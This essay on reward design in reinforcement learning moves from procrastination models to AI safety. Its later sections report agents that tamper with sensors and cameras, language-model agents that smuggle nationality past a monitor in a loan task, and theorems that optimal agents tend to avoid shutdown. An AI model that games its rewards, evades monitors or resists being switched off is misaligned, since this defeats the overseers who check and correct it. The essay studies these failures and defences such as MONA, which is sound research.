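A common fault was what Wang and colleagues call reward flooding, in which small rewards on many steps outweigh the reward for finishing. One reward function gave 0.02 for every step forward, which looks harmless for the same reason that P25's 0.3 did. The agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. With their discount factor of 0.99, moving forward forever would be worth 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2, while reaching the goal is worth at most 1.

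Wang and colleagues then let the model revise its code up to three times before the full training run. After a trial of 500 episodes, a program sent the model the results, along with a warning if, for example, the agent collected a lot of reward but rarely succeeded. The table shows final success rates for four of the nine MiniGrid tasks.

| Task | No extra reward | One attempt | After revision | Written by a person |
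|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Revision produced large gains on the tasks with keys and doors, which have clear subgoals to reward. On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents with no extra reward had the highest average success, so shaping was unnecessary, as it was for most of the Hungry-Thirsty participants.

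It is less clear that the feedback caused the gains, because the revision prompts also contained a list of common mistakes that the single attempt didn't have. When the model got only the success rate and average reward from the trial, DoorKey-8×8 reached 68.6% and KeyCorridor 11.5%. Adding the list, but still no warnings about the particular run, raised these to 87.6% and 70.7%. The list's general advice therefore seems to account for much of the improvement.

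A stricter comparison gave the model the same advice and a full description of the task from the start. It covered three language models, with ten training runs for each combination:

| Model | Task | One informed attempt | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
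| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Ten runs are too few to rule out a useful gain, and DeepSeek had no room to improve on DoorKey-8×8. Still, a good description and a warning about common mistakes may help a designer more than an elaborate feedback system.

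Testing several candidates also helps. Wang and colleagues trained agents on every combination of five rewards and five random seeds for DoorKey-8×8, and attributed 96% of the variation in success to the choice of reward, though with a wide margin of error. Generating three rewards, trying each briefly and keeping the best gave a success rate of 92.3%, close to the 97.6% reached after revision.

Automatic feedback can also make a reward worse. The warning about high reward and low success only works if the task defines success. Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot has to move forward, has no such definition, so the program recorded a success rate of zero and reported after every trial that the agent was exploiting its reward. In response, the model removed parts of the reward that had been working. Agents trained on the revised rewards reached an average return of 525, while agents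 that spent the same total number of episodes on the task's own reward reached 882. A different check, based on whether returns were rising or falling, stopped the false warnings but didn't improve the results.

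## What if the student keeps putting work off?

Many real students plan to start their work next week, and when next week comes, they plan to start the week after. Exponential discounting is time consistent, so it can't produce this pattern. A model of procrastination needs present bias, which is extra weight on whatever happens now.

### How waiting reverses a preference

Hyperbolic discounting multiplies a reward that is d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how steeply the weight falls. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives an example with k = 1 and one-day steps. An agent choosing between $100 today and $110 tomorrow values them at 100 and 55, so it takes the $100. If the same sums are 30 and 31 days away, their values are 3.23 and 3.44, so it prefers to wait for the $110. The two options are equal when the first payment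 is nine days away. Once the payment is closer than that, the agent switches to the $100, although the offer is the same. An exponential discounter with a daily discount factor of γ never switches, because it compares 100 with 110γ every day.

A k of 1 is very steep, since it halves a reward's value after one day. Zhang and Ma (2024), in *Temporal discounting predicts procrastination in the real world*, estimated k for 84 students from choices between real sums of money. The most impatient student had a k of about 0.25 per day and would also switch, six days before the first payment. Anyone with a k below 0.1 would always wait for the $110.

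Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is easier to calculate with. An immediate reward keeps its full weight, and a reward t steps away is multiplied by βγᵗ, where β is a number from 0 to 1. At β = 1 this is exponential discounting. At β = 1/2 and γ = 1, every future reward counts half, however far away it is. The agent then prefers $110 to $100 when both are in the future (55 against 50), and chooses the $100 only when it is available immediately and the $110 is not (100 against 55).

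With β = 0.4 and γ = 1, Silver's student can procrastinate. From Class 1, studying appears to be worth −2 + 0.4 × 8 = 1.2, while opening Facebook once, quitting and then studying appears to be worth −1 + 0.4 × 6 = 1.4. She opens Facebook and quits as planned, but then faces the same choice in Class 1 and opens it again, so she never studies even though she always intends to study next time. A larger reward for passing doesn't help, because it raises both options equally. Lowering the reward for opening Facebook from −1 to anything below −1.2 helps, because studying right away then appears to be worth more.

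### A course with two projects

*Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) describes a student who must complete two small projects by the end of a three-week course. Her effort for a week is 1 if she only attends class, 4 if she also does one project and 9 if she does both. Finishing the course earns her a reward of 16. With β = 1/2 and γ = 1, she always counts that reward at half its value, even in the last week, because it comes after the work.

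Doing the projects in different weeks takes the least effort, 9 in total, and leaves her with a net reward of 7. The table shows how the effort appears to her each week if she has done no project yet.

| Week | Postpone | Do one project now | Final reward, halved | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + ½(4 + 4) = 5 | 4 + ½(4 + 1) = 6.5 | 8 | Postpone |
| 2 | 1 + ½ × 9 = 5.5 | 4 + ½ × 4 = 6 | 8 | Postpone |
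| 3 | Not possible | Not enough (both cost 9) | 8 | Drop out |

In week 1 the student plans to do one project in each of the next two weeks. In week 2 she decides to do both in week 3. In week 3 the cost of 9 exceeds the 8 at which she values the reward, so she drops out with no reward after incurring costs of 2. Kleinberg and Oren write that she plans from the start to do both projects in the last week, but by their numbers, from week 1, that plan appears to cost 6, more than the 5 for doing one project in each of the last two weeks.

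This student is naive, which means she doesn't expect her future self to be biased. A sophisticated student has the same bias but foresees its effects. O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* made this distinction central to the subject. In week 2, a sophisticated student knows that if she postpones, she will end up dropping out, losing 1 and earning nothing. Doing one project seems to her like a loss of 6, but it leads to a reward she values at 8, so she does it. In week 1 she can safely postpone, because she knows she will start in week 2. She does one project in each of weeks 2 and 3 and ends with 7, the best possible result.

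### Three ways to get her to finish

A designer who wants the naive student to finish could raise the final reward, set an earlier deadline, or give some of the reward sooner. The table uses Kleinberg and Oren's numbers to illustrate how the three compare. It assumes that the student feels the reward for a project at full weight in the same week as the work.

| Design | Total reward | Naive student | Sophisticated student |
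|---|---|---|---|
| Original course | 16 | Drops out in week 3 | One project in each of weeks 2 and 3 |
| Final reward of 19 | 19 | Both projects in week 3 | Both projects in week 3 |
| One project due by the end of week 2 | 16 | One project in each of weeks 2 and 3 | One project in each of weeks 2 and 3 |
| 2 for each project and 12 at the end | 16 | One project in each of weeks 2 and 3 | One project in each of weeks 2 and 3 |

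Any final reward above 18 makes the naive student finish, because half of it exceeds 9. It doesn't change when she works, so her total effort is 11 instead of 9. It also makes the sophisticated student's schedule worse. She now knows that she would finish even if she postponed again in week 2, so she no longer has a reason to start then. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) shows that this effect can be more extreme. In some tasks, a sophisticated agent starts for one reward but refuses to start for a larger one.

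The deadline is Kleinberg and Oren's solution, and it removes the option to postpone in week 2. Having fewer options helps this student only because the student has present bias.

Paying her 2 points for each project changes the comparison in week 2. Doing one project now appears to cost (4 − 2) + ½(4 − 2) = 3, while postponing both appears to cost 1 + ½(9 − 4) = 3.5. So she does one in week 2 and the other in week 3. Any payment between 1 and 7 points per project gets her to finish, and if it is above 3, she starts in week 1. If it is above 7, less than 2 points remain for the end of the course, and she doesn't attend the last week.

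Dividing the 16 points into smaller rewards helps only if the student counts each one at full weight in the week she earns it. If she counts them at half weight even then, as she does the final reward, she still drops out. A designer would therefore do better to give her something she values immediately than points towards a final grade.

The deadline and the early payments both work for any β above 1/3. With only a final reward, the designer has to offer more than 9/β, which is 27 at β = 1/3. If students set their own deadlines, a naive student sees no need for one, and a student who only partly foresees her bias may choose a bad one. Razumovskii (2026), in *Essays in Economic Theory*, finds that each type of agent has a single best design for an interim deadline, so a teacher with a mixed class may have no deadline that suits everyone.

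### When foresight helps and when it hurts

The economist George Akerlof described putting off mailing a package for months, each day resolving to send it the next. Such delays can do great harm if the cost of the task grows. Suppose a task costs 1 today and its cost rises by 50% with each day of delay. To a naive agent with β = 1/2, doing it tomorrow always appears to cost 75% as much as doing it now, so the agent keeps putting it off. After ten days, the task costs about 58. Kleinberg and Oren proved that whenever a naive agent's costs grow exponentially with the size of the task, the task must contain a large structure like Akerlof's.

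A sophisticated agent can't do nearly as badly. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that its total cost is never more than 1/β times the minimum, or twice the minimum when β = 1/2. But an agent that knows about its bias and underestimates it can do as badly as a naive one.

When an agent chooses when to collect a reward, the advantage reverses and the naive agent does better. Suppose a prize is worth 1 on day 1 and grows by half each day until day 10, when it is worth 38.4. On day 9, an agent with β = 1/2 takes the prize, because the next day's larger prize seems worth only 0.75 times as much. A sophisticated agent foresees this on day 8, so it would take the prize then. The same reasoning applies on every earlier day, so it takes the 1 on day 1. A naive agent expects to hold out until day 10, so it waits until day 9 and gets 25.6. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a naive agent always collects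 at least a fraction β of the best possible total in such tasks, while a sophisticated agent may collect an exponentially small share.

A reward that grows with time may therefore help a naive agent wait but have no effect on a sophisticated one. The right incentive depends on what the agent believes about its own future choices, which a designer can't infer from the reward values alone.

### Points for the best action now

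Potential-based shaping is a general way to calculate early payments. A student with present bias counts the immediate change in potential fully but multiplies later changes by β, so the potentials no longer cancel. With γ = 1, shaping changes the value she assigns to moving to s′ by (1 − β)Φ(s′), plus a term that is the same for every action.

When the optimal values are used as potentials, Silver's student sees 0 for studying in Class 1 and −1 for opening Facebook, whatever β is. So even at β = 0.4, she stops procrastinating and studies at once.

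A team of psychologists and computer scientists tested such points on people. They gave 111 online workers ten days to complete five writing assignments, with a $20 bonus for finishing all five. Some workers saw an ordinary to-do list, and some saw a list with the same number of points for every assignment. The others saw calculated points, which showed how much closer each assignment would bring them to the bonus, so the more unpleasant an assignment was, the more points it earned. The points weren't worth any money.

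Among workers with calculated points, 85% completed all five assignments, compared with 56% of the other workers. Equal points didn't help, as 54% of workers finished with them and 59% finished with no points. Most of the benefit came at the start. Calculated points raised the share of workers who completed a first assignment from 60% to 87%, and about 95% of all workers who completed one went on to complete all five.

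In another experiment, the workers had two projects of five assignments each, one paying $20 and the other $1 for about the same amount of work. With points based on the length of each assignment, 42% of the workers spent time on the $1 project, compared with 11% with calculated points, which were negative for that project. With calculated points, 42% finished the $20 project, compared with 35% without any points, but this difference could be due to chance.

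To calculate these points, the team needed a complete model of the task, including how unpleasant people found each assignment, which they measured in an earlier survey. They knew what finishing was worth because they were paying for it. Few teachers know this much about their students. Workers could also tell from the points which assignments mattered, so the experiments don't establish that the points worked by overcoming a present bias.

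### Several reasons for starting late

Someone who starts late hasn't necessarily changed a plan. Chebolu and Dayan (2024), in *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, studied 173 psychology students who had to take part in seven hours of experiments during a 16-week semester. The students' progress fell into eight patterns, including early completion, steady work and a rush before the deadline. Chebolu and Dayan modelled the task as an MDP in which a simulated student decides each week how many half-hour units to attempt. Each unit takes effort, leaves less time for leisure and succeeds with a fixed probability. They then looked for reasons to delay:

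- The reward comes at the end of the semester. With γ = 1, the student works early. With γ = 0.9, she works near the deadline, because effort seems smaller when it is far away and leisure is available now. She always meant to do this, so she isn't breaking a plan.
- She discounts effort more steeply than reward. In these simulations the reward came as soon as she had done seven hours, so ordinary discounting gave her no reason to wait. But with a discount factor of 0.9 for rewards and 0.5 for effort, she planned in the first week to start two weeks later, and after two weeks put it off for another two.
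- She is waiting for an interesting experiment, which has a 5% chance of appearing each week. A student with γ = 1 waits. At γ = 0.9 she takes the dull work available now, so in this case impatience prevents delay.

To see how the second reason works, suppose a task takes an effort of 4 and immediately gives a reward of 5. With these two discount factors, doing it now is worth 5 − 4 = 1, but doing it in three weeks appears to be worth 5 × 0.9³ − 4 × 0.5³ ≈ 3.1, more than at any other time. Although each discount is exponential, combining them makes the student's plans inconsistent over time, so the student will always plan to do the task in three weeks.

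Giving the reward sooner removes the first kind of delay but not the second, which disappeared in the simulations when the rewards were larger. Neither change addresses the third kind, where the student may be right to wait. Chebolu and Dayan compared the simulated patterns with the real ones only by eye, and several causes could produce the same pattern, so their results don't show how common each cause is.

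Other evidence supports more than one explanation. Zhang and Ma, who collected the students' data, found that those who discounted money more steeply did their work later on average (a correlation of 0.28, or about 8% of the variation). Discounting was more weakly linked to the day students finished and to their scores on a procrastination questionnaire, and neither link was statistically significant. In *A neuro-computational account of procrastination behavior* (Le Bouc and Pessiglione, 2022), people who discounted future effort more steeply chose to put tasks off until tomorrow more often and took longer to return forms from home. How steeply they discounted rewards had no significant effect on either. *Now or later* fitted a reinforcement-learning model to the progress of Zhang and Ma's students and found that discounting, effort and the chance of completing planned work were all important.

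Even one person's β may vary between settings. In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2025) had workers divide about 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and compared choices made two days ahead with choices made when work was about to start. Present bias was far greater when the consequence of the choice was certain. A β measured in one setting may therefore give the wrong reward values in another.

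### What does a procrastinator want?

A designer may also try to infer a person's goals from their behaviour, and procrastination makes this harder. The student who attends two weeks of the course and then drops out looks irrational to an observer who assumes consistent planning, because if she valued finishing enough to attend, she should have finished. An observer who knows that she is naive with β = 1/2 can work out that finishing is worth between 11 and 18 to her. If β were 1/4, the same behaviour would imply a value between 13 and 36.

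Evans and colleagues wrote a program that infers an agent's goals and biases together. It compares many possible agents, with different preferences, beliefs, discounting and tendencies to make random errors, by calculating how likely each would be to act as observed. In their example, agents on a small grid are looking for somewhere to eat. A naive agent takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. A sophisticated agent with similar preferences takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

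In one test, the agent chose doughnuts twice and the café once, by the longer route. The program put the probability that it preferred the café at 59%. A version without time inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as an error. When 50 people saw the same three trips, 54% thought the agent preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points, which is compatible with an even split. Nobody checked the program's inferences with a person who had made such choices, so agreement with human observers can't show that it is right about real people's goals.

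The same route can have other explanations. People who knew nothing about the agent's earlier choices cited temptation less often than a simple preference or a false belief, such as not knowing that a nearer doughnut shop was open. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) warns that a program can do arbitrarily badly if it assumes the wrong bias. Knowing the right bias doesn't fully solve the problem, because different rewards can still lead an agent with that bias to the same behaviour, as Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*.

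## Does rewarding long-term results make an agent safer?

Rewarding long-term results doesn't necessarily make an agent safer. The student harms herself by procrastinating because she gives the future too little weight, and a more patient agent might avoid this. But a patient agent also prepares for later rewards, and if those rewards contain a mistake, it may prepare for something its designer never wanted.

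Suppose a cleaning robot can empty its dirty water into a nearby drain. This earns 5 at once, but the drain blocks and the robot loses 20 three steps later. A myopic robot uses the drain every time. A robot with γ above 0.63 doesn't use it, because 20γ³ is then more than 5. The myopic robot also never stops to charge its battery if charging earns no immediate reward.

Suppose a sensor measures how clean the floor is, and honest cleaning earns 1 on every step. The robot could instead spend one step tampering with the sensor, earn nothing on that step, and then collect 2 on every later step without cleaning. Honest cleaning is worth 1/(1−γ) and tampering is worth 2γ/(1−γ), so tampering is optimal at any γ above 0.5, while the myopic robot keeps cleaning.

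A longer horizon helps in the drain example because the reward includes the later harm, but it does damage in the sensor example because the reward doesn't account for the tampering. Looking further ahead makes an agent respond to more of the reward the designer specified, including any mistakes in it.

### Approval in place of future reward

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep useful foresight without the incentive to tamper. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". The agent learns only from the immediate reward of each step, but an overseer adds a score for how useful the step looks for the rest of the task. In each state, the two methods choose the action that maximises:

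Ordinary reinforcement learning: r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

MONA: r(s, a) + A(s, a)

Here v(s′) is the value of the next state and A is the overseer's approval. With the ordinary rule, a large reward at the end makes every step that led to it more attractive, even if nobody understands how those steps produced it. With MONA, a preparatory step gains nothing from the later reward, so it has to look good to the overseer when the agent takes it.

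Farquhar and colleagues prove this with a causal diagram. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has one to control only the current step's state, reward and approval. A MONA agent can therefore still gain from a single action that looks better than it is, such as telling users what they want to hear. MONA targets only multi-step reward hacking, which needs at least two steps, none of them enough by itself.

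If the approval A(s, a) is the expected discounted optimal value of the next state, the MONA rule is the maximisation in the Bellman optimality equation, so the myopic agent's policy is optimal for the original reward. But setting the approval this way requires someone to have already solved the problem, as does shaping by the optimal values.

Approval can also work when it is far from ideal. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval reflects how well some expert would do from the next state, the MONA policy does at least as well as the expert. Even a bad expert may be enough. In Silver's student problem at γ = 1, suppose the overseer scores each step by how well a student who acts at random would do afterwards, using the values given earlier:

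| State | Right action | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | Study: −2 + 2.7 = 0.7 | Facebook: −1 − 2.3 = −3.3 |
| Class 2 | Study: −2 + 7.4 = 5.4 | Sleep: 0 |
| Class 3 | Study: 10 | Pub: 4.8 |
| Facebook | Quit: −1.3 | Keep scrolling: −3.3 |

The right action scores highest in every state, so the trained student earns 6 starting from Class 1. She was trained on the results of a random student, who earns −1.3 on average from the same start.

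The agent can outperform the overseer in this way, but it can't learn to work toward a later payoff that the overseer doesn't foresee. Suppose the overseer expects Class 3 to lead only to one night at the pub and values it at 1. Studying in Class 2 then scores −1 and sleeping scores 0, so the student sleeps, although she would pass at once if she ever reached Class 3. An ordinary learner that reached Class 3 a few times would discover the pass. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a mistake, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. MONA gives up brilliant strategies that the overseer can't understand, as well as harmful ones.

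### Tests on language models and a gridworld

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small settings, each with a deliberately flawed reward. Both methods received the same rewards in the two language-model tasks, which used Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps each.

In the first task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The model was prompted to program badly because it was already too good at such problems for training to show an effect. Over ten runs, the ordinary agents learned to write tests that were too easy, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. They earned more reward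 than the MONA agents but did worse on separate, thorough tests.

In the second task, the model summarised an invented loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the correct label 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. Over five runs, the MONA agents scored about 0.4. The ordinary agents scored higher because they had learned to pass on the nationality in a form the monitor didn't detect. Their scores fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications.

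The monitor didn't cause the hiding. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality, but the results barely changed. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began.

The third setting is a four-by-four grid where an agent pushes boxes into a hole. Each box in the hole earns a reward of 1, and each step subtracts 0.01. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent that first interferes with the camera can push in two boxes and earn the reward twice. The approval came from the values of a policy that does the task as intended, sometimes with random noise added.

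When the agent planned one step ahead, it behaved as intended. It tampered with the camera more often as its planning horizon grew. When approval was noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, it could perform well without tampering at some horizon. MONA also corrected an agent that started with a policy of always tampering, so it does more than steer early exploration away from the camera.

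Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed the contrast for neural-network agents from the original result files, and then replaced the perfect approval with one that a program had learned from examples:

| Agent | Tampered with the camera | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

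The last row is weak evidence for safety. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million for the others, and mostly with one run per setting. An agent that fails at nearly everything also has little opportunity to tamper. The perfect approval in the second row came from a solution to the true objective, which a designer wouldn't have in a real task. The gridworld therefore shows that MONA removes the incentive to tamper, but not that anyone can supply approval good enough to make the agent useful.

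### Where the approval comes from

The protection depends on how the overseer forms a judgement. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval of each summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from it. The hidden use of nationality returned because summaries that leaked it led to better-scoring decisions. An overseer who predicts whether a step will help is safer than one who judges the step by what actually happens. At the extreme, an overseer who plays out the whole task and rewards each step by its real result is doing ordinary reinforcement learning.

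Even when the reward is a predicted judgement, the harmless step must score higher than the harmful one. Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, a podcast interview with one of MONA's inventors, raised this point about the programming task. Easy tests can be just as correct as thorough ones, so a score for correctness alone gives the agent no reason to write thorough tests. Lindner replied that the agent would also have no reason to shift to easy ones, and that the scoring model probably scored thorough tests slightly higher anyway. The team hadn't run the experiment with a score for correctness alone. Lindner expects human overseers to have the same useful bias, because preparations for reward hacking usually look odd.

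Filan also raised the researcher Richard Ngo's objection that people approve a step by imagining where it leads, so an agent can benefit when they imagine wrongly. In Ngo's example, an AI writes the first paragraph of a book. The reader pictures a book that will sell well, doesn't realise that it will be propaganda, and approves. Training on that approval then reinforces the start of a harmful plan, although the agent never looks beyond one step.

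Such a mistake does more damage when it affects more of the student's choices. If the reward for the pub is too high, a patient student may work through two classes to get there, whereas if only the approval for going to the pub is too high, it affects only her choice in Class 3. But an overseer who overrates the pub will probably also overrate the steps that lead to it, and then the student behaves much as she would with the faulty reward. Approval is safer when the overseer's mistakes at different steps are unrelated.

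Supplying approval also takes a lot of work. *MONA* allows for elaborate methods, including whole research projects to judge a single step, and the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that accurate rewards for individual steps require expertise and careful annotation. Approval may not avoid every risk of long-term training, either. Carlsmith argues in the report *Scheming AIs* that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to acquire goals that extend beyond the training episode, which could lead it to fake good behaviour. Carlsmith's argument also covers training on short episodes if it aims to produce long-term planning, and approval for future usefulness seems to fit that description.

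### Does patience favour keeping options open?

A more general worry is that a far-sighted agent might avoid being switched off whatever its goal is, because many goals are easier to reach with more options. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this for optimal policies.

For a small example, suppose an agent can switch itself off or enter a corridor. Once off, it stays off. From the corridor it picks one of two rooms and stays there for ever. Each state, including being off, has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1, which the agent receives on every step it spends there. Call these rewards d for off, h for the corridor, and a and b for the rooms. After multiplying both returns by 1 − γ, the agent compares

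d with (1−γ)h + γ × max(a, b)

Since d is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability that the corridor is better equals the average of the expression on the right. The average of h is 1/2 and the average of the larger of two draws is 2/3, so the probability is 1/2 + γ/6. With nine rooms, the average of the largest draw is 0.9, so the probability is 1/2 + 0.4γ.

| γ | Corridor is better, two rooms | Corridor is better, nine rooms |
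|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 65% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 90% |

Extra rooms make no difference to a myopic agent, which compares only the next two rewards, but they can matter to a patient agent, which compares one permanent outcome with the best of several.

The theorem holds even without random rewards. At γ = 1, where only the long-run average counts, any three different rewards can be assigned to being off and to the two rooms in six ways, and switching off is best in only two of them. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, at least as many arrangements of the same rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller. A further result holds at every γ, but it requires everything the agent could do after one action to have a matching copy after the other, which is less common.

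They measure the "power" of a state by the best return available from it, averaged over many reward functions and rescaled:

POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × average of [v∗(s) − R(s)]

In the example with two rooms, power is 1/2 when the agent is off and 2/3 in the corridor for every γ between 0 and 1, but a higher γ makes entering the corridor optimal for more reward functions. In other problems, γ also affects which action gains more power. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), suggests that short-sighted optimal policies may gather short-term power and far-sighted ones long-term power.

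These results are counts of reward functions, but designers don't pick those at random. Silver's student, for example, ends her own episode by passing because her rewards make that the best choice. Turner and colleagues accept this point but warn that it may be hard to write rewards without such bad incentives.

A larger gap lies between trained policies and the optimal policies in finite problems that the theorems cover. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Turner has since argued that trained policies don't optimise reward. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to close the gap in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that training gives an agent some goal consistent with its training rewards, and prove under further simplifying assumptions that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. But whether a trained agent has a goal is much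 of what the critics dispute.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that neither the theorems nor the informal arguments support a claim strong enough to establish a serious risk to humanity. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that power is useful for many goals, but that this is likely to predict behaviour mainly where agents have a chance of near-absolute power. The theorem gives designers of small problems a good reason to check what a patient agent does near an off switch, though it is a poor basis for predicting what a particular trained agent will do.

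### Agents that should have been myopic

Setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee a myopic agent. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

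Cooperating loses 0.5 now and gains 1 on the next step, so it is optimal for any γ above 0.5. At γ = 0 the agent should always defect. Cooperation counts as failure here because it means the agent has learned to influence its later rewards.

Agents that used a simple policy-learning method with γ = 0 passed the test. Many failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each learner still ignored future rewards, but those that happened to cooperate collected higher rewards and were copied more often. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made failure more common.

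Q-learning sometimes failed without any such selection. In three of five runs with γ = 0, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Cooperating looked about as good as defecting because the agent mostly repeated its last action. Most of its cooperation therefore came just after it had cooperated, with a reward of 0, and most of its defection came just after it had defected, with a reward of −0.5.

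Krueger and colleagues largely fixed the problem by moving the learners between copies of the environment after every step, so that the benefit of cooperating went to a different learner. But with ten learners moved after every step, cooperation still reached 20% in some cases. The fix also didn't work well in a simulated news site, where recommendations changed what users liked and which users came back. Population-based training there made predictions of users' clicks more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Because such changes were built into the simulation, it shows how a training method can increase them but doesn't measure how large they are on real sites.

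A designer can introduce this kind of selection by accident. Training many myopic agents and keeping those with the best long-run results favours agents that influence the future, whatever γ each one used. The same could happen to agents trained with MONA.

### Choosing a horizon for the task

When the rewards are right, these results give no reason to prefer a short horizon. The myopic student never passes, and when rewarded with approval, she depends on an overseer to predict something she could have learned herself. Agents may also need to practice long tasks at full length. *h1* (2025) trained a language model on mathematics problems with several linked steps. Training on up to three steps raised its accuracy on four-step problems from 6.70% to 15.55%. Improving accuracy on single steps was not enough to produce such gains.

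When an agent can prepare in advance to exploit its rewards, the evidence favours a short horizon with approval, but that evidence comes from three settings that the researchers designed to bring out such exploits. Tests of coding agents suggest that longer tasks offer more opportunities for them. *SpecBench* (2026) found that its measure of reward hacking rose with the size of the program the agent had to write. The measure was lower in more capable models, but not zero. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related DeepSeek models and found much more reward hacking in the one with extra reinforcement learning. Neither study isolated the effect of the training rewards' horizon, so they don't show that a shorter one would have helped.

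Better checks are another remedy. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a set of very long programming tasks, agents attempted a forbidden shortcut at least once in 15 of the 20 audited tasks, but no shortcut earned any reward. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to monitor their systems and correct faulty rewards before turning to MONA. They would use MONA when even rare hidden failures are unacceptable and the designer doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all.

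An intermediate horizon isn't always a good compromise. If the cleaning robot adds up a fixed number of rewards without discounting, it needs to count four to account for the blocked drain, but tampering with the sensor already beats honest cleaning, by 4 to 3, when it counts three. No horizon makes this robot behave well in both situations, so the designer has to repair the sensor or find an overseer who knows about the drain. In the gridworld, by contrast, Farquhar and colleagues could safely use longer horizons when blocking the camera took more boxes and therefore more preparation. They recommend guessing low when the designer doesn't know how long the preparation would take.
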